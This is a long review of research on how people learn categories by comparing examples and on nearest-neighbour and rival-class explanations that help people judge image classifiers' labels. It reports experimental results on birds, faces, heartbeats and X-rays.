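Higgins and Ross (2011), in *Comparisons in Category Learning*, tested whether people learn categories better from pairs of the same type or pairs of different types. In their first experiment, 40 students studied drawings of two types of alien, Deegers and Koozles. Four features, such as the antennae, had one value in 75% of Deegers and 25% of Koozles, and two other features were the same in every alien. On each of 24 trials, a student saw two labelled aliens and listed how they were the same and different. One group always saw two of the same type, and the other always saw one of each. The students then classified 32 single aliens. Those who had studied mixed pairs got 70% right, and those who had studied same-type pairs got 60%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that a feature shared by two Deegers looks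 typical of Deegers even if every Koozle has it too.

Their second experiment used photographs of six families of birds, including finches, warblers and swallows. Each of 48 students saw a labelled bird and then chose between two labels for another bird ("Is this a Finch or a Warbler?"). For three of the families, the second bird always belonged to the same family as the first, and for the other three it never did. Half the students saw the two birds side by side, and half saw them one after the other. In the final test, everyone sorted new birds, one at a time, into the six families, so guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

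| | Families learned from different-class pairs | Families learned from same-class pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Birds side by side | 46% | 39% |
| Birds one after the other | 37% | 32% |

Different-class pairs again worked better. The gain from seeing the birds together was slightly larger, but it came from comparing two groups of 24 students and was not statistically significant. Nobody told these students to compare anything, and they gave only category judgements, so the benefit of different-class pairs doesn't depend on asking for a comparative response.

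Same-class pairs are also useful, particularly when the common feature is hard to see. Higgins and Ross argue that if a category depends on relations beneath the surface, as types of mathematics problem do, learners first need to discover what its members have in common. What people look for within a same-class pair also matters. Ichien and Kan (2025), in *Comparisons promote a tradeoff between generalization and individuation*, showed 352 people pairs of paintings by the same artist and asked half to name a similarity and half a difference. In a surprise test, participants judged whether new paintings were by any of the artists they had seen. Those who had looked for similarities were right 68% of the time, and those who had looked for differences 64%. The similarity group had higher sensitivity ($d'$ of 1.01 against 0.77) and about the same criterion. Looking for differences worked better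 in a second experiment, which tested whether people recognised the particular paintings they had seen.

So a developer who wants to know what twenty mislabelled terns have in common should probably look for similarities among them, even though contrasting pairs are better for learning to tell terns apart.

The order of cases has a similar effect even when they appear one at a time. In blocked order, all the examples of one class come before the next class starts, while mixed (interleaved) order shuffles the classes. Higgins and Ross describe an experiment by Kornell and Bjork in which people learned painters' styles better from mixed order. The usual explanation is that learners compare each painting with the last one they saw, which in mixed order is usually by a different painter. A rival explanation is that attention fades over a run of similar paintings. *What Is the Mechanism Underlying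 the Interleaving Effect in Category Induction* used eye-tracking to test this. In one of its experiments, attention declined during blocked study, but the size of the decline didn't predict how well people classified afterwards.

Mixed order isn't always better. *What you learn is more than what you see* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2015) describes a study in which people who had seen French words grouped by pronunciation rule were better at identifying the rule in new words than people who had seen them in mixed order. Ichien and Kan summarise the pattern across such studies: mixed order works better when all the cases look alike, both within and between classes, as terns do, and blocked order works better when they all look different. A model might also give very different-looking photographs the same label, and an inspector trying to find what connects them might do better to see several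 in a row.

### Pairs against single cases as training

All this concerns which cases to show. Jacoby, Massey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparisons in Adaptive Perceptual Category Learning*, varied the response as well, and asked whether people could learn categories entirely from comparative judgements. Their 75 students learned to recognise 22 men by name, from four photographs of each. The students trained in one of three ways:

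- In single classification, they saw one face and chose its name from all 22.
- In dual classification, they saw two faces side by side and chose a name for each.
- In paired comparison, they saw two faces and clicked on the one that matched a name ("Which one is Ryan?").

All three groups got feedback after every answer. Software used each student's errors and speed to choose which faces to show next, and dropped a face once the student had got it right four times in a row. Training ended when the student had mastered all 22 faces. Everyone took the test in the single-classification format, immediately after training and again a week later, with one old and one new photograph of each man.

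| | Single classification | Dual classification | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed in training | 235 | 220 | 137 |
| Minutes of training | 34.6 | 29.9 | 16.4 |
| Correct on immediate test | 88% | 84% | 62% |
| Correct a week later | 64% | 63% | 41% |
| Percentage points gained per 10 minutes, immediate test | 28.9 | 32.4 | 47.5 |
| Percentage points gained per 10 minutes, a week later | 21.3 | 24.5 | 32.7 |

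The last two rows average each student's own rate, so they differ from rates calculated from the group averages. By these rates, comparison seems to be by far the most efficient way to learn. The students who trained on pairs knew much less at the end, but they had spent less than half as long as the single-classification group.

Jacoby and colleagues suspected that this advantage was an illusion. A student who guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of being right on a pair, but only 1 in 22 on a single face. Four correct guesses in a row happen about once in 16 tries with pairs and once in about 234,000 with single faces. The comparison group could therefore be counted as having mastered faces they barely knew, and stop early. People also learn fastest at the beginning, so anyone who stops early will have a high average learning rate, whatever the method.

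To separate the method from the stopping point, Jacoby and colleagues assumed that everyone's accuracy rises along a curve of the same shape,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-at},$$

where $t$ is minutes of training and $a$ is the learning rate. The curve starts at zero and flattens out towards 100%. They calculated $a$ for each student and found no reliable difference between the groups. The group averages give a rough idea of how close the rates are. For single classification, 88% after 34.6 minutes means $a \approx 0.061$, and for paired comparison, 62% after 16.4 minutes means $a \approx 0.059$. On the first of these curves, a single-classification student who stopped after 16.4 minutes would have scored about 63%, almost exactly what the comparison group scored.

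When Jacoby and colleagues measured training by the number of answers instead of minutes, comparison was slightly less effective than classification, but the difference was not significant. Each comparison took 7.2 seconds and each single classification took 8.8, so the time saved would roughly make up for learning less from each comparison.

This is decent evidence against a large advantage for comparison, but it doesn't establish that the methods are equal. The analysis uses one test score per student, which isn't enough to show whether the curve has the right shape. With 25 students in each group, a moderate difference could also go unnoticed. The test format favoured the classification groups, who had practised it throughout. Jacoby and colleagues plan to compare the methods over equal training times, which would avoid most of these problems.

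The dual-classification result may matter more for classifier inspection, because those students saw two faces at once but answered with categories, as people do with most example-based explanations. They did no better than students who saw one face at a time. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that the students may have named each face separately without comparing the two, so showing examples side by side may achieve little if the task gives people no reason to compare them.

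Comparison did help in earlier work by the same group, where it supplemented single classification. Whenever a learner had confused the same two categories twice, the software inserted a comparison between them. People learned faster with these targeted comparisons than from single classification alone, and faster than with an equal number of comparisons chosen without regard to their errors. An inspector might likewise use comparisons only for the species she keeps mixing up.

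### Asking people to name the cues

People can also compare cases to produce a list of cues for someone else to use. *Flock* (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015) presents a system that pays online workers to find features for a classifier, which are properties of a case that help to predict its class. The system shows a worker two examples, one from each class, with the labels hidden. The worker guesses which is which and then writes down how they differ. An early version displayed the labels, but Cheng and Bernstein found that people thought harder about the differences when they had to guess.

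For each data set, three workers give a reason for each of 100 pairs, which yields about 300 reasons. Software groups similar reasons, and other workers turn each group into a yes/no question, such as "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?" Three workers then answer each question for every example, and a learning program calculates how much weight to give each answer.

Cheng and Bernstein tried this on six tasks, using ten randomly chosen questions for each. The examples in each task were split evenly between two classes, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

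| Task | Workers guess the class directly | Program using workers' cues | Program using standard automatic features | Program using workers' cues and machine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64% | 74% | 69% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 72% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 56% | 65% |
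| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60% | 65% | 57% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | 61% | not tested | not tested |

The workers' cues did better than their direct guesses in five tasks and equally well in the sixth, but this doesn't show that comparing pairs produces better cues than studying single examples. Cheng and Bernstein say that workers asked directly for features tend to give shallow answers, such as "it makes me laugh" for a joke, but they didn't test that method as a control. The program also used about 30 small human judgements per example, compared with about three direct guesses, so pooling may explain part of the gain, as it did with the essays.

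The experiment does show that people can name useful cues without knowing how useful they are. When ten workers ranked the cues for each task by importance, their rankings were almost unrelated to how strongly the cues predicted the class. For example, repetition was the best predictor of a popular joke, but the workers ranked it last on average.

Flock pairs its examples at random. Cheng and Bernstein suggest that more similar pairs might reveal subtler cues, as alignment theory would predict. A later system, *AdaFlock*, chooses examples based on the current classifier's errors and found informative features in fewer rounds.

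### When the category belongs to a model

These findings should transfer easily to a model's category in one respect. The students in the face experiment learned whatever names the feedback gave them, and an inspector could learn a model's labels in the same way. She would have to sort the photographs by the model's labels, mistakes included, because sorting them by true species would teach her to recognize terns rather than the photographs the model labels as terns.

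The harder problem is that people align cases using what they perceive and already know. Gentner and Markman found that shared details seem to matter less when they lie outside the main match. In one example, two pictures each show a child looking at a pet, and viewers pay little attention to the dresser that also appears in both. Similarly, if the model relies on the grey sea behind the birds in two photographs it labels Caspian Tern, comparing them could lead an inspector to study the birds even more closely and miss the sea.

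A better pair might correct this. She could compare two Elegant Terns in the same pose, one that the model classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies, so that few differences between the birds distract her. If one stands in front of sea and the other in front of grass, the background becomes one of the most obvious differences. But this is an inference from experiments on natural or invented categories, where the relevant features were visible.

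Some cues are invisible to people, and others go unnoticed unless people look for them. Cheng and Bernstein acknowledge that Flock works only if workers can perceive and identify the features. On the hotel reviews, a program that used only the words and word pairs in the text got 87% right, while the workers' cues gave 72%. The program must have picked up patterns that those ten cues did not capture, even though the workers could read every word. With images, a model could depend on fine texture that people would not notice by comparing any pair of photographs.

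An inspector could estimate how much she is missing by running Flock's procedure on the model's labels instead of the true ones. Workers would compare photographs that the model calls Caspian Tern with photographs that it calls Elegant Tern, and a program would try to predict the model's label from the cues they name. If the program were right on 95% of new photographs, those cues would be enough to predict most of the model's labels, though the model might be using something else that is correlated with them. If the program were right on only 60%, the workers would have missed most of what separates the two labels, even if their reasons sounded convincing.

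## Showing a prediction next to similar training cases

To learn a model's category by comparing photographs, an inspector needs a way to choose them. Most tools that explain a classifier with examples choose the training photographs closest to the inspected one in the model's own embedding and show them next to the prediction.

### How software finds the neighbours

To find neighbours for the Elegant Tern that the bird model labels Caspian Tern, software compares its embedding with those of the training photographs and displays the closest few with their labels. The embedding usually comes from the last layer of the network before the class scores. Closeness need not mean straight-line distance. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, use cosine distance instead,

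$$d_{\cos}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert},$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. It is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, even if the entries of one are much larger.

Which training cases the software searches also matters. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen searched only the class that the model had predicted. For the mislabelled tern, that search can return only Caspian Terns, so three matching labels are no evidence that the prediction is right. The inspector can judge only by how much the birds look alike. The heartbeat tool in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* searches all 81,123 training beats, so the 50 neighbours it returns can have different labels.

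An ordinary network computes its scores without looking up any stored photographs. Software finds the neighbours afterwards, so they give a clue to how the network represents the tern but play no part in producing the label. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the neighbours to choose the label. The one that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen built finds the 20 closest training photographs and outputs their most common label. If 14 of the 20 were Caspian Terns, it would output that label with 70% confidence. Its accuracy on the CUB-200 test photographs was only slightly lower than that of an ordinary network with the same embedding, at 85.46% compared with 85.83%.

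### What neighbours can reveal

Similar training cases can suggest what the model responds to. In the heartbeat study, one participant saw that all the similar beats had a broad central spike, a known sign of the class the model had predicted, and concluded that the model was right. Ten of the 14 participants reasoned in clinical terms like these. When participants saw highlighted stretches of the trace instead, they often couldn't tell whether the height, the width or something else had mattered.

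If the search covers all classes, the neighbours' labels can also show how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction that 45 of 50 neighbours share is safer than one that only 25 share, and ten neighbours with a different label are more worrying if they are the ten closest. Sometimes the uncertainty comes from how the data were labelled. The physicians who labelled the heartbeats could see the beats before and after each one, but the model couldn't, so the data contain nearly identical beats with different labels. Seeing these beats led some participants to ask how the labels had been assigned.

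Finally, neighbours that look nothing like the case may mean that it is unlike anything in the training data. The software always returns the closest cases, however far away they are. The heartbeat tool shows their order but not their distances, which its designers thought would mean little to physicians, so users have to spot a poor match by eye. Users who spot one may still misread it. One class of irregular beat made up only 2.7% of the data, and the model classified 70.5% of those beats correctly, compared with 99.6% of normal ones. When such a beat had odd neighbours, participants didn't realise that the model had been trained on too few examples, although they understood this once the researchers explained it. An embedding that has missed the relevant features can produce equally odd neighbours, and users can't tell from the display alone which of the two causes is responsible.

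The participants were 11 physicians and three medical students. With each display, they judged 12 beats, of which the model had classified eight correctly and four incorrectly. They agreed with 73% of the wrong predictions when they saw highlights, but only 48% when they saw neighbours. They agreed with 64% of the right predictions with highlights and 70% with neighbours, so the neighbours didn't just make them more suspicious of every prediction. Adding the tool's editor for altering beats made little difference (they agreed with 50% of the wrong predictions and 67% of the right ones).

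These results are encouraging, but participants made only 56 judgements of wrong predictions with each display. The study also counted "not sure" as not agreeing, and participants who didn't accept a wrong prediction often wanted more information rather than rejecting it. Wanting more information may be right in a hospital, where a physician can order another test, but it doesn't show that the participants knew the correct class.

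### Accepting and rejecting labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen gave the accept/reject task to 320 online workers. About half judged images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Besides the model's label and confidence, some saw the three nearest neighbours and others saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that seem to have influenced the label most.

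| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |
| Heatmap from GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Heatmap from Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |

On ImageNet, the group that saw neighbours scored highest. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report significant differences between this group and two of the heatmap groups, but not between it and the group that saw only the confidence. On dog breeds, people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence.

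People's prior knowledge may explain this. When the model called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the lorikeets beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. When the model confused two similar breeds, such as a Bernese mountain dog and a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked much like the misclassified dog. Alignment theory predicts that differences are easier to find between similar things, but people also have to know which differences separate the breeds.

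*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) found a similar effect of familiarity. Ford and Keane showed 96 English speakers a classifier's labels for handwritten digits, each with three neighbours. Some digits were familiar Arabic numerals and others came from Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know. People took longer with the Kannada digits and had more trouble telling right labels from wrong ones. Everyone saw neighbours, so the experiment can't show whether neighbours helped, only that they didn't make up for the missing knowledge. The paper also describes earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues with familiar digits, in which neighbours made people rate wrong labels as less wrong, although people still recognised the labels as errors.

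The dog result also depends heavily on the test's unusual mix of images, two thirds of which had wrong labels. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the images they had tampered with and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original collection, the group with neighbours scored 82.88%. A rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.5 scored 81.14%, and every other group scored lower than this rule.

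So the same people did badly on one mix and best on the other. This would happen if they were more willing to accept labels, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that people who saw neighbours or either of the classifier's own heatmaps tended to accept more labels.

They also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. The six did about as well as the online workers who saw neighbours, so knowing how the software finds neighbours doesn't seem to have helped much, though both groups of researchers were tiny.

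### Matching parts instead of whole pictures

An embedding of a whole photograph includes the background. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen give the example of an ibex, a wild goat, photographed against a cloudy blue sky. Their nearest-neighbour classifier labelled it a parachute because the closest training images showed parachutes against similar skies.

Their remedy compares parts of photographs. Software first finds the 50 nearest neighbours in the usual way. It divides each photograph into a grid of 49 patches, each with its own embedding, and matches patches in the new photograph to patches in each neighbour. It then reorders the 50 neighbours by the similarity of their five best-matched pairs of patches and predicts the most common label among the top 20. The inspector sees up to five neighbours with boxes around the matched patches, so she can see whether the software paired the tern's bill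 with another bill or with a patch of sea.

They built two versions, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which match patches by different methods. They tested the displays on 355 online workers, about 60 per display. For each classifier, they used 300 bird photographs that it had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly.

| What people saw with the label and confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
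|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 |
| Neighbours by whole image | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 |
| Neighbours with matched patches, EMD-Corr | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 1.04 |
| Neighbours with matched patches, CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 |

(The 96.3% and 50.3% follow from the overall accuracies, since half the labels were wrong. The sensitivities follow from the two rates under the simple signal detection model.)

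People who saw ordinary neighbours rejected only 18.47% of labels, although half were wrong. With matched patches, people rejected about a third. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen conclude that ordinary neighbours tend to make people trust wrong labels, because they are chosen to resemble the photograph whether or not the label is right. They suggest that patches help because the reordered neighbours are more varied, and because a box around an irrelevant bit of background gives people a reason to doubt the label.

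However, the group with ordinary neighbours had the highest sensitivity ($d'$) of the four, so they may have been at least as good as the others at telling right labels from wrong ones, but used a criterion that was far too lenient. With an unbiased criterion, a $d'$ of 1.35 would give an accuracy of 75%, compared with 72% for a $d'$ of 1.17. The patches may have helped largely by making people stricter, and telling people that half the labels were wrong might have done the same. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the groups judged different photographs because each classifier makes its own mistakes.

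Two more groups saw the same neighbours as the patch groups but without the boxes, which allows a cleaner comparison. They scored 64.1% and 65.7%, while the patch groups scored 67.6% and 69.7%. The boxes seem to help with birds, perhaps because they make it easier to align two photographs. On ImageNet, where people knew most of the classes, the boxes made no significant difference.

The 2021 comparison is better evidence about the effect of neighbours than the 2022 one, at least for familiar objects, because every group in 2021 judged the same network's labels. In the 2022 study, the group without neighbours judged a different classifier, whose errors may have been easier to spot. This could explain why people without neighbours scored higher on ImageNet that year (81.56%) than people with ordinary neighbours (75.76%), the opposite of the order in 2021.

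Both studies used ResNets, a family of networks from the mid-2010s, so the exact percentages may not apply to current classifiers. Better classifiers make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors is probably between classes that look alike, as in the dog experiment. But people's tendency to accept a label when similar pictures appear next to it shouldn't depend much on which network chose the pictures.

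### Neighbours that expose the model's mistakes

A display can also show whether the model classified the neighbours correctly. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from a short profile, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For half the cases, a feature-based explanation showed how much each detail or word had counted towards the prediction. For the other half, an example-based explanation showed the two nearest training cases, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it.

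| | Alone | With prediction and feature weights | With prediction and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The model was right on 62.5% of these cases, so people shown neighbours did better than either the model or people alone. They couldn't have reached this accuracy by copying the neighbours' true labels, which would have given 63% on income and 60% on professions.

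Feature weights increased overreliance, but neighbours did not measurably increase it. The researchers knew everyone's first answers, so the stricter definition of overreliance applies here too. When people had answered correctly on their own and the model was wrong, those shown neighbours kept their correct answer in 24 of 38 cases, and those shown feature weights did so in 13 of 31.

Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing that the model was wrong about both neighbours. The model's prediction was wrong in 78 of the decisions with neighbours. In 23 of those, it had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people reached the right answer in 20. In the other 55, they reached it in only 14. In this sample, the model was never wrong about both neighbours when its prediction was correct. When people noticed that it had been wrong about both, they became more confident in their own view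 or looked harder for reasons to disagree.

The display effectively gave people a rough estimate of how often the model was wrong on similar cases. Showing three nearest neighbours from the predicted class without the model's predictions for them can't provide this. A developer copying the idea should probably use labelled cases that the model did not train on, because many networks get nearly all their training cases right and the display would seldom show a mistake.

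Chen, Liao and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. Nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the neighbours from the effect of the prediction. The comparison with feature weights is more informative, because both displays included the prediction. People's comments also suggest that they learned new cues from the examples. One person noticed that a biography and its neighbour mentioned the same organisation, learned that the organisation had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

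People can also study similar cases before they start relying on a model. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, built a system that judges how well stroke patients perform an exercise of lifting a hand to the mouth. While being introduced to the system, therapists could look up similar patients and see how the model had done on them and how far human therapists had agreed. When the therapists later judged patients with the model's help, they saw feature weights instead.

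In a test, 16 therapists made more right decisions and fewer wrong ones with those introductions than with feature weights alone. The neighbours came with information about the model's accuracy and the therapists' disagreements, so the gain may have come from that information rather than from comparing patients. The gain still fits the results of Chen, Liao and colleagues, who found that neighbours were most useful when they showed where the model tends to fail.

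### Predicting what the model will say

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether seeing similar training cases helps people predict a classifier's output. In the study, 149 online workers predicted whether a classifier would label an image as related to baseball. Most of the images unrelated to baseball showed other sports. Participants also labelled each image themselves, and after each prediction they learned which label the classifier had given.

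There were three blocks of 20 images, and the classifier was right on 14 in each block. Nobody saw neighbours in the first block. In the other two, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours.

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without neighbours (of 20) | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Correct predictions with neighbours from the second block on (of 20) | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

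The difference in the third block is highly significant. But someone who recognised every baseball image and always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. Participants could recognise the images almost perfectly, so even with neighbours they did only slightly better than if they had assumed the classifier was always right.

Participants seem to have treated the neighbours as votes. Those who saw neighbours predicted better than those who didn't when most neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did. The researchers had deliberately picked many images whose neighbours came from the other class, so the neighbours were often misleading.

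The neighbours were also an imperfect guide to this classifier. A network turned each image into 4,096 numbers, and a second program learned to label images from those numbers. To find neighbours, the researchers reduced the 4,096 numbers to two and used those to measure the distances between images. This reduction lost information and did not account for which of the original numbers the second program relied on. Neighbours from a layer closer to the classifier's decision might have been more useful.

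More worryingly, neighbours made people worse at labelling the images themselves. Participants who saw no neighbours labelled 98.1% correctly. The other group labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, but 92.4% and 93.4% once neighbours appeared. On one image, they were right 56% of the time with neighbours, compared with 99% for people who saw it alone.

That is a problem for people looking for errors, because they need their own view of what an image shows. It also fits the earlier evidence that people's category judgements depend on the other cases they have in mind. As a simple precaution, the inspector could label the image before seeing the neighbours, though Glasgow and colleagues did not test this.

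### When people and models disagree about similarity

All these displays assume that cases the model treats as similar will look similar to people. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards a network for separating the classes. Two butterflies that look quite different can end up next to each other as long as both lie on the butterfly side of the decision boundary.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, try to correct this with comparative judgements. They showed online workers a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. Each answer gives a triplet of the reference $x^r$, the image $x^+$ that the worker chose, and the other image $x^-$. They collected 4,000 triplets for photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 for chest X-rays of healthy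 people and people with pneumonia.

They then trained a network to minimise a sum of two penalties:

$$\lambda \Big[-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x)\Big] + (1-\lambda)\Big[\sum_{(x^r,x^+,x^-)} \max\big(d(x^r,x^+) - d(x^r,x^-) + 1,\; 0\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm term is the usual classification loss, and is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The other term is large when distances in the embedding don't match people's judgments of similarity. It is zero only if the chosen image is at least one unit closer to the reference than the other image. If the distances are 2 and 5, there is no penalty, because $2 - 5 + 1$ is below zero. If they are 3 and 2.5, the penalty is 1.5, and training pulls the chosen image closer to the reference and pushes the other away. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

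To test the result, they asked workers to classify new images with the help of one neighbour from each class. The workers didn't see the model's prediction. Some saw neighbours from an ordinary classifier's embedding, some from the embedding trained on triplets, and some saw random examples of each class.

| How software chose the examples | Butterfly or moth | Healthy or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
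| Ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random examples | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Embedding trained on triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifier was right more than 97% of the time on both tasks, but its neighbours were significantly less helpful than random examples on butterflies and no more helpful than random examples on X-rays. With neighbours from the new embedding, people with no medical training classified almost 80% of the X-rays correctly.

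The gain is surprisingly large, because the new neighbours didn't look much more similar. When workers compared neighbours from the two embeddings, they preferred the new one only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52% for X-rays, which was not a significant difference. But they compared only neighbours from the predicted class, so much of the improvement may have come from better examples of the other class.

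Triplets might also help merely by giving the network extra information about the classes. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using drawings of two invented insects and a program in place of a person. Accuracy was 72% with triplets made from the class labels alone, and 96% with triplets in which both candidates came from the same class and which therefore contained no information about class. The simulated judgements of similarity seem to have made the difference.

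An embedding that matches human perception can also be used to push people towards an answer. In another condition, Liu and colleagues showed people the nearest example from the predicted class and the most distant one from the other class. People's accuracy rose to 97.8% on butterflies and moths, and to 90.0% on X-rays, because the model was nearly always right and the display made its answer look obvious. The same display would also make a wrong answer look obvious, and Liu and colleagues advise against using it in practice.

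Neighbours chosen by a separate model of human similarity judgments might look convincing but have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Liu and colleagues therefore train a single network both to classify and to match those judgments.

Their method suits someone who wants help classifying butterflies or X-rays better than someone inspecting a model, because retraining replaces the model being inspected. If the original model groups terns by the grey sea behind them, the neighbours it retrieves will look odd to a birdwatcher, which could help her find the fault. An embedding trained on human judgements might hide the fault by returning terns with similar bills. She could retrieve neighbours with both embeddings and look first at the photographs for which the two sets differ most.

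## Adding examples from the rival categories

Neighbours from the predicted class are only weak evidence for a label, because the software picks the closest matches whether or not the label is right. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs of each species, and a few of them may well resemble the bird being classified even if it belongs to another species. Suppose the best match looks good for 95% of right labels and 85% of wrong ones. If half the labels are right, seeing a good match raises the chance that the label is right from 50% to 53%.

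The inspector needs to know whether the bird looks more like a Caspian Tern than like any other species it could be. If the screen shows only Caspian Terns, she has no examples of the other species to compare the bird with.

### One photograph from each likely species

*PCNN* stands for "probable-class nearest neighbours", the display that Nguyen and colleagues designed to supply the other half. It takes three steps.

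1. The classifier scores the photograph, and software keeps the $K$ classes with the highest scores. The version for people uses $K = 5$.
2. In each of these classes, the software finds the training photograph closest to the new one in the embedding.
3. The inspector sees the new photograph and its top label next to the five neighbours, one from each class.

For the tern, she might see a Caspian Tern, an Elegant Tern, a Least Tern, a Forster's Tern and an Arctic Tern. The Caspian Tern still looks like a good match, but now she can see that the Elegant Tern has the same slim bill. Different-class pairs like this helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

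The display works best if the true species is one of the five. Nguyen and colleagues started from a classifier whose top label was right on 85.86% of test photographs and whose top five labels included the true species on 97.48%. When this classifier was wrong, the display would therefore have included the true species about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of errors, all five species would have been wrong, and the inspector might have accepted the first because it matched the photograph reasonably well.

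One photograph per species also doesn't show how much a species varies. If the only Elegant Tern on the screen has a solid black cap and the bird she is identifying has a streaky winter cap, she may rule out the right species. Showing two or three photographs of each species would help, but they would soon fill the screen.

### A comparator that re-ranks the labels

The same comparisons can improve the model's own labels. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, an image comparator, that scores how likely two photographs are to show the same species, from 0 to 1. To compute the score, it turns each photograph into a grid of 49 patches, then relates the patches within each photograph and then across the two.

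To train the comparator, the researchers made 19 pairs from each of the 5,994 training photographs. Ten paired the photograph with close matches of its own species. The other nine paired it with the closest photograph from each of the nine species the classifier ranked next. On new pairs, half of which contained two photographs of the same species, the comparator was right 94.44% of the time.

Training the comparator on similar-looking pairs of different species made the final bird classifier more accurate. It was right on 88.59% of test photographs with those pairs, but on only 86.55% when Nguyen and colleagues took the different-species photographs from random species instead. A random pair, such as a tern and a sparrow, can be so easy to tell apart that the comparator learns little from it.

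To re-rank the labels, software multiplies the classifier's confidence in each of its top ten classes by the comparator's score for the nearest photograph in that class:

$$\text{new score}_k = C_k(x) \times S(x, x_k),$$

where $C_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that photograph $x$ belongs to class $k$, $x_k$ is the closest training photograph in that class, and $S$ is the comparator's score for the pair. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, in *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, give a real example with an Elegant Tern. The classifier had a confidence of 0.64 in Caspian Tern and 0.31 in Elegant Tern. The comparator gave the two pairs 0.33 and 0.99. The products are 0.21 and 0.31, so Elegant Tern moves to the top.

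With this method, the accuracy of the strongest bird classifier re-ranked in the main tests rose from 85.83% to 88.59%. The same comparator raised the accuracy of a much weaker classifier, which it had not been trained with, from 60.22% to 83.60%. But it barely helped another that was already right 87.04% of the time. Multiplying the two scores was also safer than using the comparator alone, which lowered accuracy from 78.75% to 75.34% in one test on dog breeds. The main drawback is that the method is slower, taking about 65 seconds instead of 9 to label 1,000 photographs.

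When Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked the bird labels using only the similarity between embeddings, without a trained comparator or the classifier's confidence, accuracy fell to 60.20%. The comparator reached 87.72% with the same photographs. The photographs evidently contain enough information to separate the species, but closeness in the original embedding is a poor guide to the right one. An inspector who sees five rivals should compare the birds themselves rather than assume that the one the software ranks closest is correct.

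Re-ranking also makes the neighbours a real part of the explanation because, unlike neighbours that software looks up afterwards, they help to determine the final label. But as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the neighbours explain only the re-ranking. We still don't know why the classifier initially gave Caspian Tern 0.64.

### What rival examples did to people's answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the display on 60 volunteers with no special knowledge of birds, using the accept/reject task. Alongside the new photograph, 33 volunteers saw its five nearest neighbours from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the top five species. Both groups also saw the model's confidence in its top label. Each person judged 30 labels from the re-ranked model.

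| | Five neighbours from the predicted species | One neighbour from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Judgements of right labels | 465 | 406 |
| Judgements of wrong labels | 525 | 404 |

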